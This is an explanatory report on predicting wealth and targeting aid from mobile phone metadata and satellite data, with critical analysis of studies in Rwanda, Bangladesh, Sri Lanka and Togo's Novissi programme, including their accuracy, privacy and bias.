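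Blondel and colleagues report that the strongest ties lie inside dense groups, while weaker ties connect one group to another. This fits the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that acquaintances bring opportunities that close friends don't. *Computational Socioeconomics* (Gao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) cites exceptions from research on 11 population-scale networks, where ties between very distant parts of a network were no weaker than ties within a neighbourhood.

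A *structural hole* is a missing link between two of a person's contacts. Someone with many structural holes connects people who have no direct contact with each other, and may hear of opportunities from several separate circles.

### Early evidence on networks and wealth

Eagle and colleagues tested these ideas on British communities. They had records for August 2005 from more than 90% of the country's mobile phones and over 99% of its landlines, which formed a network of 65 million numbers and 368 million two-way ties. They used the landlines to match each community to a telephone exchange area, and compared each area's calling patterns with an official deprivation index for 32,482 small areas. The index combined income, employment, education, health, crime, housing and environment.

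| Measure | Correlation with prosperity |
|---|---|
| Evenness of calls and structural holes combined | 0.78 |
| Evenness of calls across contacts | 0.73 |
| Structural holes | 0.72 |
| Evenness of calls across regions | 0.58 |
| Number of contacts | 0.44 |
| Call volume | −0.33 |

Residents of Stoke-on-Trent, one of the least prosperous places, called more than the national average but had one of the lowest diversity scores. The study could not show whether varied contacts increase prosperity or prosperity leads to more varied contacts. Education might increase both. Correlations between areas also tend to be higher than correlations between people.

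Wealth also affects whom people call. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) gives *homophily*, the tendency to form ties with similar people, a central role in its review of how social networks sustain inequality. Leo and colleagues measured homophily by matching Mexican phone records to customer data from one bank. They sorted 992,538 people into nine classes by average monthly card purchases and counted the ties within and between classes. They compared these counts with those in 100 randomised networks, made by shuffling the links while keeping each person's number of contacts the same.

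People in every class had more ties within their own class or with neighbouring ones than expected by chance. Members of the richest class had about 2.25 times as many ties to each other as expected, and the very richest individuals had about eight times as many. Middle-class people had more ties with richer classes than with poorer ones. The number of contacts a person had was only very weakly related to their wealth.

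Luo, Morone and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Personal Economic Status from Social Network Location*, looked beyond direct contacts. They built a network of 107 million numbers from 122 days of records in a Latin American country and matched 502,000 of the users to their credit card limits. One of their measures was *collective influence*, which is high for someone surrounded by well-connected people:

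CI = (k − 1) × the sum of (kⱼ − 1)

Here k is the person's number of contacts, and the sum covers everyone a chosen number of steps away, each of whom has kⱼ contacts. Luo and colleagues found that two steps were enough. Suppose two people each have four contacts and five people two steps away. If the first person's five have 11 contacts each, the score is (4 − 1) × 5 × (11 − 1) = 150. If the second person's five have three contacts each, the score is (4 − 1) × 5 × (3 − 1) = 30. The scores differ only because of the people two steps away, whom neither person called.

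When the researchers combined collective influence with age, they reported an R² of 0.99, but this measures how well the score predicts the share of wealthy people in a group, not how well it identifies wealthy individuals. They sorted people into groups by score and fitted a line to the share of wealthy people in each, defining "wealthy" as having a credit limit above $4,000. If that share rose in even steps from 10% to 40% across ten equal groups, a straight line would fit perfectly and R² would be 1, but knowing someone's group would account for only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Even in the highest-scoring groups of the real study, about 30% of people weren't wealthy. The difference between group and individual fit also helps explain how the number of contacts could fit group shares well in Luo's data but hardly track individual wealth in Leo's.

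Luo and colleagues then tested collective influence by texting a credit card offer to about 657,000 people. In the tenth of recipients with the highest scores, 0.87% asked for the card, compared with 0.26% in the lowest tenth. The researchers report a threefold gain over 48,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 0.33% responded. But the response rate across all ten groups was 0.63%, almost twice the random group's, although a random sample of the same population should have roughly matched it. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from some other difference between the random group and the rest. The highest-scoring tenth responded only about 1.4 times as often as the average recipient. Interest in a credit card is also only an indirect sign of wealth.

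The two Latin American studies provide little evidence about the poor, because everyone whose wealth they measured was a bank customer. Even the bottom tenth in Luo's data had credit cards. Luo and colleagues also could not rule out that richer people had larger networks simply because they could afford more calls.

### Conflicting results from poorer countries

Researchers repeated parts of this work in Côte d'Ivoire, with conflicting results. *Ubiquitous Sensing for Mapping Poverty in Developing Countries* (2013) reported that several features of calls between areas, including their diversity, were strongly correlated with poverty. According to a summary by Tan and colleagues, a 2014 study by Smith-Clarke and colleagues found that poorer areas in Côte d'Ivoire and a second, unnamed developing region had less phone activity, fewer connections and lower entropy.

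Mao, Shuai and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying socio-economic indicators in developing countries from mobile phone communication data*, used Ivorian records from the same five months as Smith-Clarke and colleagues. They tested a version of the British diversity measure, but only one of their indicators was consistently related to income and poverty. This was the share of calls between an area and other areas that the area's own residents started. Its correlation was 0.80 with income and −0.83 with the poverty rate. Measures of movement between areas were not significantly related to either.

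The positive finding is weaker than it looks from those figures. Economic data existed for only ten large zones, and the researchers compared ten indicators with four economic statistics, once using the number of calls and once using their duration. With about 80 overlapping comparisons on ten data points, some high correlations would probably appear by chance. A shuffling test showed that chance was unlikely to explain the result for the outgoing share taken alone, but the test did not allow for the number of indicators they had tried.

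Mao and colleagues also adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to rank regions by their importance in the call network. Richer regions did not consistently rank higher in the published scores, although Tan and colleagues say they did. Savanes, in the zone with the lowest income, came sixth of 19 regions, and Haut-Sassandra, a poor region with a large cocoa trade, came third. The measure seems to reflect a region's economic role more than its residents' incomes.

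Most studies of individuals in poor countries fed network features into a model along with many others, so they show that call records as a whole contain information about wealth, but not whether diverse contacts do. The relationship between the features and wealth also differs between countries. In research that Tan and colleagues summarise, Blumenstock found that models accounted for about 33% of the variation in wealth when he trained and tested them within Rwanda or within Afghanistan, but only 5 to 7% when he trained them in one country and applied them to the other.

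### Scoring people through their contacts

A person who applies for aid can agree to the use of her own records, but some features also need other people's:

| Feature | Whose records it needs |
|---|---|
| Call volume, top-ups, radius of gyration | The applicant's |
| Entropy of contacts | The applicant's, with a code for each contact |
| Overlap, structural holes | The applicant's and her contacts' |
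| Collective influence at two steps | Also those of her contacts' contacts |

If everyone has ten contacts, about the average in the British network, a two-step score can draw on the records of 100 people besides the applicant. Most of them will probably never hear of the programme. Their records affect her score, and if the operator scores every subscriber, her records also affect theirs. The data also include people who use a different operator, because a call record identifies both parties. Leo and colleagues' data included such people, each with a unique code.

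Refusing to share data doesn't fully protect a person whose contacts have agreed to, because the contacts' wealth can also reveal that person's own. Suppose that one subscriber in ten is rich, that everyone has the same number of contacts, and that rich people have 2.25 times as many rich contacts as they would by chance, as in Mexico's richest class. Then 22.5% of a rich person's contacts are rich, compared with about 9% of anyone else's. If an analyst knows the wealth of one of a stranger's contacts, and that contact is rich, the chance that the stranger is rich rises from 10% to 22.5%. If the analyst knows the wealth of five contacts and three are rich, it rises to about 59%. This calculation treats the contacts as independent, but real contacts often know one another, so the true figure is probably lower.

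The same inference can harm an applicant. A cleaner who often phones her wealthy employers, or a widow whose brother has done well abroad, may look richer than she is. She could correct this only by no longer calling them.

Programmes can limit the problem by starting with features that use only the applicant's records, then testing whether features that also use other people's records improve accuracy enough to justify including them. None of the network studies above made that comparison for choosing aid recipients. A programme that needs only the entropy of contacts can delete the contact codes once the software has computed the score.

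### Gaps in the records

Many people carry SIM cards from several operators because calls within each network are cheaper. Suppose Grace, from the earlier example, uses one SIM to call two of her four contacts and another to call the other two. Each operator sees ten calls and two contacts, so her volume and degree are half their true values. Her H falls from 2 to 1, while D stays at 1. These changes could make her look poorer, even though they result only from her choice of tariff. A SIM shared by several people has the opposite effect, because their combined activity appears to be one person's.

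Phone operators record calls made through internet apps such as WhatsApp only as data traffic. Smartphone owners, who tend to be better off, are more likely to use these apps, so they may seem to call less than they do. A model trained before the apps spread will then estimate their wealth incorrectly.

Records from a single operator also distort the network because they omit calls between two people who both use other operators. Orange had about a third of mobile subscriptions in Côte d'Ivoire when Mao and colleagues did their research. If people chose operators at random, 44% (⅔ × ⅔) of the pairs among an Orange customer's contacts would be two people who both used other operators. The records would show a structural hole between them even if they talked every day. Friends often choose the same operator, which would make the true share smaller.

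Restricting the data in other ways has a similar effect. People in Leo's full phone network had an average of 24 contacts, but the average was four in the part that the researchers could match to bank customers. They probably counted contacts in this smaller network, so the missing contacts may partly explain why they found only a weak link between contacts and wealth.

Sparse towers mainly affect measures of movement. Bafing, a poor region in north-western Côte d'Ivoire, had only nine Orange towers. A farmer there could walk 6 km to market without leaving the area of one tower, and her radius of gyration would be zero. A phone can also switch between two distant towers while its owner stays at home. If the towers are 15 km apart and each handles half of her calls, her radius would be 7.5 km. In the city, where towers are close together, a short bus ride may pass several. Differences in a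 model's movement data can therefore reflect the layout of the network rather than the behaviour of its users.

Analysts can find many of these faults by adding a few questions to the survey that supplies the ground truth: how many SIMs the person uses and from which operators, who else uses the phone, and how often they call through an app. They can then check whether the model makes larger errors for people who share a phone or divide their calls between networks. They can also compare the movement features of people who live near many towers with those of equally poor people who live near one.

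## Training a model and drawing a poverty map

Making a poverty map from phone records takes six steps. Analysts:

1. survey a sample of subscribers about their wealth;
2. link each person's answers to the features from that person's phone records;
3. fit a model that predicts the answers from the features;
4. test the model on surveyed people whom they left out of the fitting;
5. use the model to score every subscriber;
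6. assign the subscribers to places and average their scores.

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) followed these steps in Rwanda, and *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* describes them in enough detail to show where errors can enter.

### Surveying subscribers and linking their records

In 2009, Rwanda's largest mobile operator had about 90% of the market and 1.5 million registered SIM cards. The researchers took the 800,000 numbers that had been active in each of three recent months and drew a random sample from every district. Interviewers tried each number up to three times. They reached 61% of the sample, and 97% of those people agreed to take part. The study used 856 of these interviews, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Respondents received about $1 and gave permission to link their answers to their call records. The operator supplied the information needed to match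 phone numbers to the coded records.

This survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. The interviews were too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used an asset index. They left land out of the index because most people in a pilot couldn't quickly work out how much they owned. Most Rwandan households lived by subsistence farming, so a farmer with good land and few possessions would have looked poor in the training data.

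Most of the phones that interviewers failed to reach were switched off or disconnected. If poorer people switch off their phones more often to save the battery, the sample was richer than subscribers as a whole.

### Fitting a model

The researchers wrote a program that generated features by combining a few simple operations in every permitted order, rather than choosing features by hand. One combination keeps only calls in working hours, groups them by week, averages their length in each week and measures how much the weekly averages vary. The program produced 5,088 features per person.

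With more features than people, an ordinary regression could fit the 856 wealth scores perfectly even if they were random numbers. The researchers therefore used an *elastic net*, a regression that penalises large weights. It minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × the sum of [αβ² + (1 − α)|β|]

Each β is the weight on one feature, λ sets the size of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The |β| part pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and the β² part keeps the remaining weights small. The best version kept 101 features.

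Many later projects have used decision trees. A tree might first split people by whether they usually buy more than $1 of airtime at once, and then by whether they have more than 20 contacts. Each person ends up in a small group, and their predicted wealth is the average for the surveyed people in that group. Single trees are unstable, because swapping a few interviewees can change the early splits and all the later ones that depend on them.

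A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the surveyed people and limits which features are available at each split. The trees make different mistakes, so their average prediction is usually more accurate than a single tree's.

Gradient boosting builds small trees in sequence. Suppose three people have wealth scores of 2, 4 and 9. The model starts by predicting the average, 5, for everyone, which leaves errors of −3, −1 and +4. A small tree then separates the third person, who uses mobile data, from the other two. It predicts an error of −2 for the pair and +4 for the third person. The model adds only part of each correction, here half, so its predictions become 4, 4 and 7. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors of −2, 0 and +2. After enough rounds the model would reproduce all three scores almost exactly, along with any mistakes in the survey, so analysts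 have to limit the number of trees or the size of each correction.

In Rwanda, a random forest did slightly worse than the elastic net, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.68, perhaps because the sample was small.

### Testing on held-out people

A model can fit its training data well and still predict poorly for other people, so the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. This method divides the surveyed people into five groups, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been tested once. The correlation of 0.68 comes from this test and means that the predictions accounted for about 46% of the variation in wealth between individuals. The AUC was 0.81 for identifying the poorest quarter of respondents but only 0.72 for the poorest 5%.

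The researchers also tried much simpler models. A model using five intuitive features, including call volume and radius of gyration, had a correlation of 0.44, and one using only the best single feature reached 0.61. That feature measured how evenly a person's contacts spread their text messages over the days of the week, so it came entirely from other people's behaviour. Blumenstock and colleagues write that nobody could have predicted its importance and that they don't expect it to be as informative elsewhere. It was also the best of 5,088 candidates on the same test groups, so its high correlation is probably partly due to luck.

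The full model's result may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same five groups to choose the penalty and to report accuracy. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, recommend a separate test set where there are enough data. The Rwandan team could make a stronger check, because a government survey had measured the same kinds of possessions.

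### From home towers to district averages

The model then scored 1.5 million subscribers, which matches the number of registered SIM cards. Only 800,000 of those cards had met the survey's activity rule, so the model apparently scored many people who used their phones less than anyone in its training data.

To place subscribers on a map, the researchers treated each person's main tower between 8 pm and 6 am as their home location. Using towers from all hours gave nearly identical results. They then drew a polygon around each of the country's roughly 300 towers, containing every point closer to that tower than to any other. These *Voronoi polygons* approximate the areas the towers serve.

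Towers don't follow district borders, so each district's score was a weighted average of tower scores. The weight was the share of the tower's polygon inside the district. Suppose a district contains all of tower A's polygon, where subscribers have an average score of 0.4, and a quarter of tower B's, where the average is 1.2:

(1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2) / 1.25 = 0.56

This formula does not include the number of people living near each tower. If tower A has 9,000 subscribers and tower B has 1,000, spread evenly over their polygons, the district's average per subscriber is only 0.42.

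*Better coverage, better outcomes?* (Koebe, 2020) lists further problems with tower polygons. They leave no gaps, although about 90 million people in Africa had no network coverage in 2019, and they don't overlap, although real coverage areas do. Weighting by area also gives a lake as much influence as a town of the same size. Koebe used satellite images of settlements to correct the weights, then tested the corrections in a simulation and on unemployment estimates for Senegal. Better approximations of coverage didn't always lead to better predictions, so it makes sense to test whether a correction helps before paying for the data it needs.

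### How the Rwandan map compared with official data

Rwanda's 2010 Demographic and Health Survey covered 12,792 households in 492 clusters, each roughly the size of a village. The model had used none of these data.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth |
|---|---|
| 856 individuals (their own phone survey) | 0.68 |
| 492 clusters | 0.79 |
| Clusters in the capital, Kigali | 0.64 |
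| Clusters outside Kigali | 0.50 |
| 30 districts | 0.92 |

The district result is impressive for a $12,000 survey, but it partly reflects the large gap in wealth between Kigali and the countryside. Outside the capital, the predictions accounted for only a quarter of the variation between clusters. Some of that weakness comes from the official survey, whose organisers shift cluster locations by up to 5 km in rural areas, and occasionally 10 km, to protect respondents' privacy.

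Only about 42% of the surveyed households owned a mobile phone, yet the phone estimates matched the district averages both for all households and for phone owners. Owners were richer than non-owners, but the average wealth of a district's owners closely tracked that of its whole population, with a correlation of 0.98. The estimates might be less accurate in a country where phone ownership varies more between regions.

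The researchers also compared the phone estimates with an older official survey. In 2010, 20 of the 30 districts had below-average wealth. The phone estimates from 2009 identified 17 of them, while the 2007 survey identified 14. Choosing 20 districts at random would identify about 13. If the 2007 survey also placed about 20 districts below average, it did barely better than chance, even though its district averages had a correlation of 0.84 with those from 2010. A few rich districts can produce a high correlation even when the other districts are ranked poorly.

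### Why averages can be accurate when individual scores are not

Some errors belong to one person, such as a trader who makes many calls but earns little. Others affect everyone in an area, such as a local discount that makes all residents call more. If individual errors have a typical size s, shared errors have a typical size b, and the area has n subscribers, then

typical error of the area average = √(b² + s²/n)

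Suppose the individual error s is 1 and the shared error b is 0.2. The typical error is then 1.02 for one subscriber, 0.37 for an average of ten and 0.20 for an average of 1,000. Individual errors nearly disappear in a large group, but the shared error remains however large the group is.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt very detailed maps. The Rwandan team published a map of patches with only 5 to 15 subscribers each, and acknowledged that no other data existed to check it at that scale. Tan and colleagues distinguish a map's nominal resolution from its *effective resolution*, the scale at which its estimates remain accurate and meaningful.

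Models also tend to pull predictions towards the middle, and averaging doesn't remove this distortion. With a well-calibrated linear model that has a correlation of 0.68, a person two standard deviations poorer than average typically gets a score only 0.9 standard deviations below average. Very poor places can therefore look less poor than they are, and very rich places less rich.

### Why an area's average says little about a resident

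Even a perfect map of area averages would misclassify many households. Suppose two districts have 1,000 households each, and 50% of households are poor in Northfield and 30% in Southfield. A programme that pays everyone in Northfield reaches 500 poor households and 500 that aren't poor, and it misses all 300 poor households in Southfield. Its exclusion error is 38% (300 of the 800 poor households), and its inclusion error is 50% (500 of the 1,000 households paid).

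The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members. A caseworker who rejects an applicant because she lives in a "rich" area makes this mistake, and so does an analyst who concludes from a district-level correlation of 0.92 that the individual scores are accurate enough to decide who is eligible.

A map can show some of the variation within places if its makers estimate the spread of wealth as well as the average. Tan and colleagues describe how Espín-Noboa and others did this for Sierra Leone and Uganda, using satellite images and online data. The spread was harder to predict than the average, with a normalised error of 0.79 against 0.45.

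### Adding satellite data

Satellites cover places with few phones or towers, and many of their images are free. In *Mapping poverty using mobile phone and satellite data*, Steele, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017) built the first predictive poverty maps from both sources. They worked in Bangladesh with the operator Grameenphone, which had 48 million customers.

The researchers used the operator's tower polygons as their common map units, which ranged from about 60 metres across in cities to 5 km in the countryside. For each polygon, they summarised the phone features of local subscribers and 25 layers of geographic data, such as night lights, vegetation, climate and distance to roads. They matched survey results to the polygons by location or home tower.

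Their Bayesian geostatistical model had two parts. One predicted poverty from the phone and satellite measures, and the other adjusted each polygon's estimate towards those of its neighbours, since nearby places tend to be alike. The model produced a range of plausible values for every polygon, so the researchers could publish maps of uncertainty beside the maps of poverty. Uncertainty was highest where data were scarce, including the south-east around Chittagong, which had few towers.

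They predicted an asset index, household income, and a score from ten questions that estimates the chance of living on less than $2.50 a day. The table gives the share of variation that the predictions accounted for in a random 20% of polygons held out for testing.

| Measure | Phone data | Satellite and map data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset index, whole country | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Asset index, urban | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
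| Asset index, rural | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Ten-question poverty score, whole country | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Income, whole country | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Summaries tend to repeat the 0.76 result, but it applies only to assets. For the score linked to consumption, adding phone data to satellite data made the predictions worse, and in cities every version explained at most 3% of the variation. For assets, adding phone data raised the national result by only 0.02 over satellite data alone. The asset test had just 117 polygons, so a gain that small could be chance. The case for using phone data to predict assets was stronger in cities, where the gain was 0.07.

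Steele and colleagues also compared their estimates for larger administrative areas with earlier official-style estimates and found correlations with absolute values of 0.86 to 0.99. Part of that agreement may arise because the ten-question score and the earlier estimates drew on the same 2010 household survey.

In *Combining disparate data sources for improved poverty prediction and mapping*, Pokhriyal and Jacques (2017) combined phone and environmental data for Senegal and checked their estimates against a census from the same period. According to Tan and colleagues, the correlation was 0.91.

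Satellite data, like phone data, predict wealth less accurately when everyone lives in similar conditions. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested satellite maps in ten countries in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*. Rank correlations with surveyed wealth were 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones.

The researchers then simulated a programme that gave aid to the poorest 20% of areas. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than surveyed wealth would have given them, mainly because the models overestimated rural wealth. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points more than it would have given them, probably because the models missed poor people in built-up areas. Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas fixed the imbalance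 only when the researchers had reliable labels for which areas were urban, and guessing the labels from satellite images didn't help.

### The Sri Lankan test of aid decisions

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a map finds the poorest places, which a ministry with a limited budget would want to know. The study covers all 13,985 of Sri Lanka's Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest administrative units. The asset index comes from the 2012 census and the phone records come from two operators in 2013, so the results don't show how well the method would work today.

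The researchers combined phone features, geographic measures and satellite images. They trained a random forest of 1,000 trees, a gradient boosting model of 300 trees and a single decision tree to recognise small divisions below a fixed level on the asset index. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they trained the models on 80% of the country's 331 larger districts, called Divisional Secretariat Divisions, and tested them on the rest, so all the small divisions in a district were used either for training or for testing.

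The researchers measured recall assuming a budget that would cover 25% of the divisions. Each test included about 2,800 divisions, so the model chose about 700, and they counted how many of those were among the 700 poorest.

| Method and test | Recall at a 25% budget |
|---|---|
| Random forest, random test divisions | 0.870 |
| Random forest, whole districts held out | 0.829 to 0.830 |
| Gradient boosting, whole districts held out | 0.830 |
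| Single decision tree, whole districts held out | 0.774 |
| Darkest places at night, same districts | 0.450 |
| Random choice | 0.250 |

The random forest thus found about 580 of the 700 poorest divisions, compared with 315 for night lights. That is a large gain, but night lights alone are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried choosing the most densely populated divisions, but recall was only 0.016. Almost none of the poorest divisions were densely populated, so choosing the least dense ones would have been a better simple rule, but the study gives no result for it.

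Accuracy was lower when the budget was tight. Of the poorest 100 divisions, the random forest identified 55% with all the data, 44% with geographic measures alone and 34% with phone data alone. These percentages count every division equally, regardless of population, so they don't measure how many poor people a programme would reach.

### Choosing where to test

Recall was 4.1 percentage points higher when the model was tested on randomly chosen divisions than when it was tested on whole districts held out of training. Most randomly chosen divisions have close neighbours in the training data. Neighbouring places often have similar wealth, similar landscapes and even the same phone tower, so the model can do well by identifying the neighbourhood. This helps less in a district with no training data.

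Linnenbrink and colleagues, who study ecological maps, conclude that random splits are suitable when the training points are spread randomly over the area to be mapped, but exaggerate accuracy when the points are clustered. Holding out large blocks is a harder test, but it can make a map look less accurate than it is. The researchers recommend measuring how far the places on the map lie from the nearest training point, then choosing test groups that lie at similar distances from the data used to train the model.

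Analysts should test a poverty map under the conditions in which it will be used. If a survey reached villages all over the country and the map only fills the gaps between them, testing on randomly chosen villages is reasonable. Steele and colleagues' results from Bangladesh come from this kind of test. If a ministry wants estimates for a province where conflict has stopped surveys, the analyst should hold out whole provinces for testing.

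Algama and colleagues also left out one province at a time. Recall for the poorest quarter of divisions within the omitted province ranged from 0.944 in the Western Province to 0.461 in the Northern Province, which the civil war had affected, and was below 0.6 in Uva and North Central. A ministry relying on the national figure of 0.83 would have been overconfident in the places where other data may be scarcest.

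### Weaknesses of the Sri Lankan map

The model made larger errors in divisions whose wealth differed more from the average of their eight nearest neighbours. The average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.079. These figures include rich pockets as well as poor ones, so they don't measure how many poor pockets the map missed. But a poor settlement beside a prosperous town is easy to miss when it shares the town's tower and landscape. Adding features that compared each division with its neighbours made almost no difference.

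The image features may also contain information about the asset scores of test divisions. The researchers used a neural network to reduce each satellite image to 128 numbers, but they have no record of what they trained it to predict or whether its training data included those scores. If it did, holding out districts later wouldn't remove the leak, and both the recall of 0.83 and the advantage of the combined model could be overstated. The combined model found 86% of the 25 poorest districts, compared with 69% for geographic measures alone and 67% for phone data alone.

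One of the geographic inputs was a map of ethnic groups. If one group is poorer on average, a model can learn to score its areas as poor regardless of conditions in a particular division. It may then overlook a poor division where most residents belong to a richer group. The study doesn't report results with ethnicity removed, so readers can't tell how much it affected the map. The researchers call for a clear justification and an audit for discrimination. They also acknowledge not having documented subscribers' consent or an ethics review.

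The map is of little use for studying urban poverty. All 1,925 divisions labelled as poor in the training data were rural, and the model ranked urban divisions less accurately (a correlation of 0.52) than rural ones (0.76).

The asset index is the most serious limitation. The researchers compared it with official estimates of consumption poverty for the 331 districts. The 25 poorest districts by assets included only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so a model that copied the asset index perfectly would miss the other eight. The overlap may also overstate how well the index matches consumption, because the official estimates also used the 2012 census. The study didn't compare the model's predictions with the consumption estimates, so the model's recall of 0.83 is not evidence that it can find 83% of the places where people consume least.

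### What to ask of a poverty map

Anyone who commissions or relies on a map like these can ask its makers for the following:

- The survey measure and its date, and how many of the poorest areas would change under another measure, such as consumption.
- Recall at the programme's real budget, next to the result for random choice. With a budget for half of all areas, random choice already finds half of the poorest ones.
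- A test that copies the intended use, with whole districts or provinces held out if the map covers places without survey data.
- Separate results for towns, rural areas and each region, since a national figure can hide a failure in one of them.
- A comparison with cheaper methods, including the last survey, population density and a model without phone data. If phone records add almost nothing, there is little reason to collect them.
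- Proof that no test answers reached the model. This covers every step that uses survey data, including the choice of features and the processing of images.
- A full list of inputs, with results both with and without ethnicity or anything that closely tracks it.
- The number of subscribers and surveyed households behind each area's estimate, with a margin of error. Suppose two areas score 0.40 and 0.45, each with an independent standard error of 0.10. There is then about a 36% chance that the ranking has them the wrong way round, so a programme shouldn't fund one and reject the other on the map alone.
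- A written limit on use. A map tested on districts can help to decide where to send surveyors or money, but it gives no grounds for refusing a household.

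## Checking who is reached and who is missed: the Togo programme

Togo's government went beyond mapping and used phone scores to decide which people to pay through Novissi, an emergency cash programme whose name means "solidarity" in Ewé. Researchers tested the scores against surveys and estimated how many poor people dropped out before the scores could affect them.

### From city workers to the rural poor

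The government launched Novissi on 8 April 2020, soon after lockdowns forced many people to stop working. It had no social registry, so it relied on a voter register, updated in late 2019, that gave each voter's home area and occupation. Informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, could dial a code on any mobile phone, enter their details and receive mobile money if they qualified. About 510,000 people received payments in this first phase.

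Later that year the government and GiveDirectly extended Novissi to the countryside, where poverty was deeper. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, they had secured enough money for about 57,000 of the 580,000 citizens in the 100 poorest cantons (Togo's smallest administrative units). They first chose which places to cover, then which people in those places would receive money.

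Aiken and colleagues ranked Togo's 397 cantons using published wealth estimates for every 2.4 km square of the country. These estimates came from satellite images and a model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged them within each canton, weighting them by population. The canton averages had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in a 2018–19 household survey, although that survey was too small to be reliable for single cantons. The ranking therefore probably missed some of the 100 poorest cantons. People registered in those cantons could not qualify, regardless of their phone records, and the accuracy figures for the rural programme don't count them.

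The researchers needed ground truth from the same areas to score individuals. In September 2020, interviewers called 30,244 numbers whose owners probably lived in the chosen cantons, and about 35% of those owners completed the survey. The researchers discarded 1,180 surveys from interviewers whose work looked unreliable, partly because the ages, sexes and home cantons they recorded often disagreed with the government's register. After the researchers also removed incomplete surveys, 8,915 remained.

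People who used their phones little were harder to reach. The response rate was 23% in the quarter of subscribers who spent least on calls and texts, and 43% in the quarter who spent most. The researchers gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of subscriber who rarely responded. This corrects for differences between respondents and non-respondents that show up in phone records, but not for other differences.

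The ground truth was a proxy means test (PMT) based on 12 household traits. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model to reproduce the PMT from about 1,000 phone features, then scored every subscriber in the country. People from the chosen cantons qualified if they registered and the model predicted that they consumed less than $1.25 a day.

Women received $14.40 a month and men $12.34, for five months. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021) reports that 49,083 people who registered in November or December 2020 qualified. A lottery divided them into 27,673 who received their first payment at once and 21,410 who received the same total between May and August 2021. The programme could not afford to pay everyone immediately, and the delay also let researchers compare the two groups. As a result, 44% of those who qualified received the emergency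 aid four to nine months after they registered.

### How well the scores found the poorest people

Aiken and colleagues simulated two programmes. They tested the real rural programme on the phone survey, using the PMT as the measure of poverty. They tested a hypothetical national programme on 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey. Interviewers had measured consumption in person for that survey, and the researchers could match these households to phone records.

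In both simulations, "poor" meant the poorest 29% and the quota was set at the same share, because Novissi could pay 29% of the people who registered in the chosen cantons. When the quota equals the number of poor people, one non-poor person is selected for each poor person left out, so exclusion error and inclusion error are equal.

| Method | Recall, rural programme | Recall, national simulation |
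|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first (Novissi's original rule) | 22% | 24% |
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
| **Phone score** | **47%** | **50%** |
| Asset index | 30% | 54% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 60% |
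| PMT | No data | 63% |

The government could have used any of the first seven methods in 2020. The last three would have required a registry with up-to-date information on every household.

Among the feasible methods, the phone score performed best in the rural programme. Its lead of eight percentage points over the prefecture rule is about four times the statistical uncertainty in that gap, if the errors in the two figures are independent. A simple rule based on phone spending did barely better than chance, so the more complicated model did improve targeting. The original rule did worse than chance, but it is unfair to judge it by this measure alone, because it was meant to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work, who were not necessarily those with the lowest long-term living standards.

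The national results are less favourable to the phone score. It led the canton rule by only two points, which could be chance, and paying farm workers first did slightly better than either. The researchers designed the farm-worker rule using survey data on how much people in each occupation consumed, so it shows the best that a rule based on occupation could do. Carrying it out would have required only the voter register.

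The PMT's 63% is probably too high for a real programme, because the researchers built and tested the formula on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. The phone score was also tested under close to ideal conditions, because the survey ended just before registration opened. The researchers found that a model and records about 18 months old did noticeably worse.

### Where the headline percentages come from

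Aiken and colleagues report in their abstract that phone scores reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21% compared with geographic rules, and increased them by 9 to 35% compared with methods that need a registry. Summaries of the study usually give the same ranges. These are relative changes, which readers can calculate from the recalls above.

| Comparison | Exclusion error, other method | Exclusion error, phone score | Relative change |
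|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, poorest cantons | 67% | 53% | −21% |
| Rural, poorest prefectures | 61% | 53% | −13% |
| National, poorest prefectures | 55% | 50% | −9% |
| National, poorest cantons | 52% | 50% | −4% |
| National, asset index | 46% | 50% | +9% |
| National, ten-question scorecard | 40% | 50% | +25% |
| National, PMT | 37% | 50% | +35% |

The first range combines results from a real programme and a hypothetical one. For the decision that Togo faced in 2020, the relevant figures are 13% and 21%. The second range comes entirely from the national simulation and leaves out the rural programme, where the phone score beat the asset index by 17 points. That result depends heavily on how the researchers measured poverty.

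### What the errors mean in people

Percentages of percentages are hard to picture. Suppose 1,000 phone users live in the chosen cantons, 290 of them are poor and the programme pays 290. With a recall of 47%, the outcome is:

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 136 | 154 | 290 |
| Not poor | 154 | 556 | 710 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

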